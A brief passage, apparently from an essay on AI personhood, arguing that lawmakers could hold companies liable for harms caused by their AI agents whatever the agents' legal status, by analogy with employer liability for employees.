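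Refusing to recognise machines as persons does not remove the danger, because a company can also say that the AI did it and nobody could have predicted it. Lawmakers could rule out both excuses by making the company liable whatever the agent's status. Many legal systems already make employers pay for certain harms their employees cause at work, even when the employee is also to blame.
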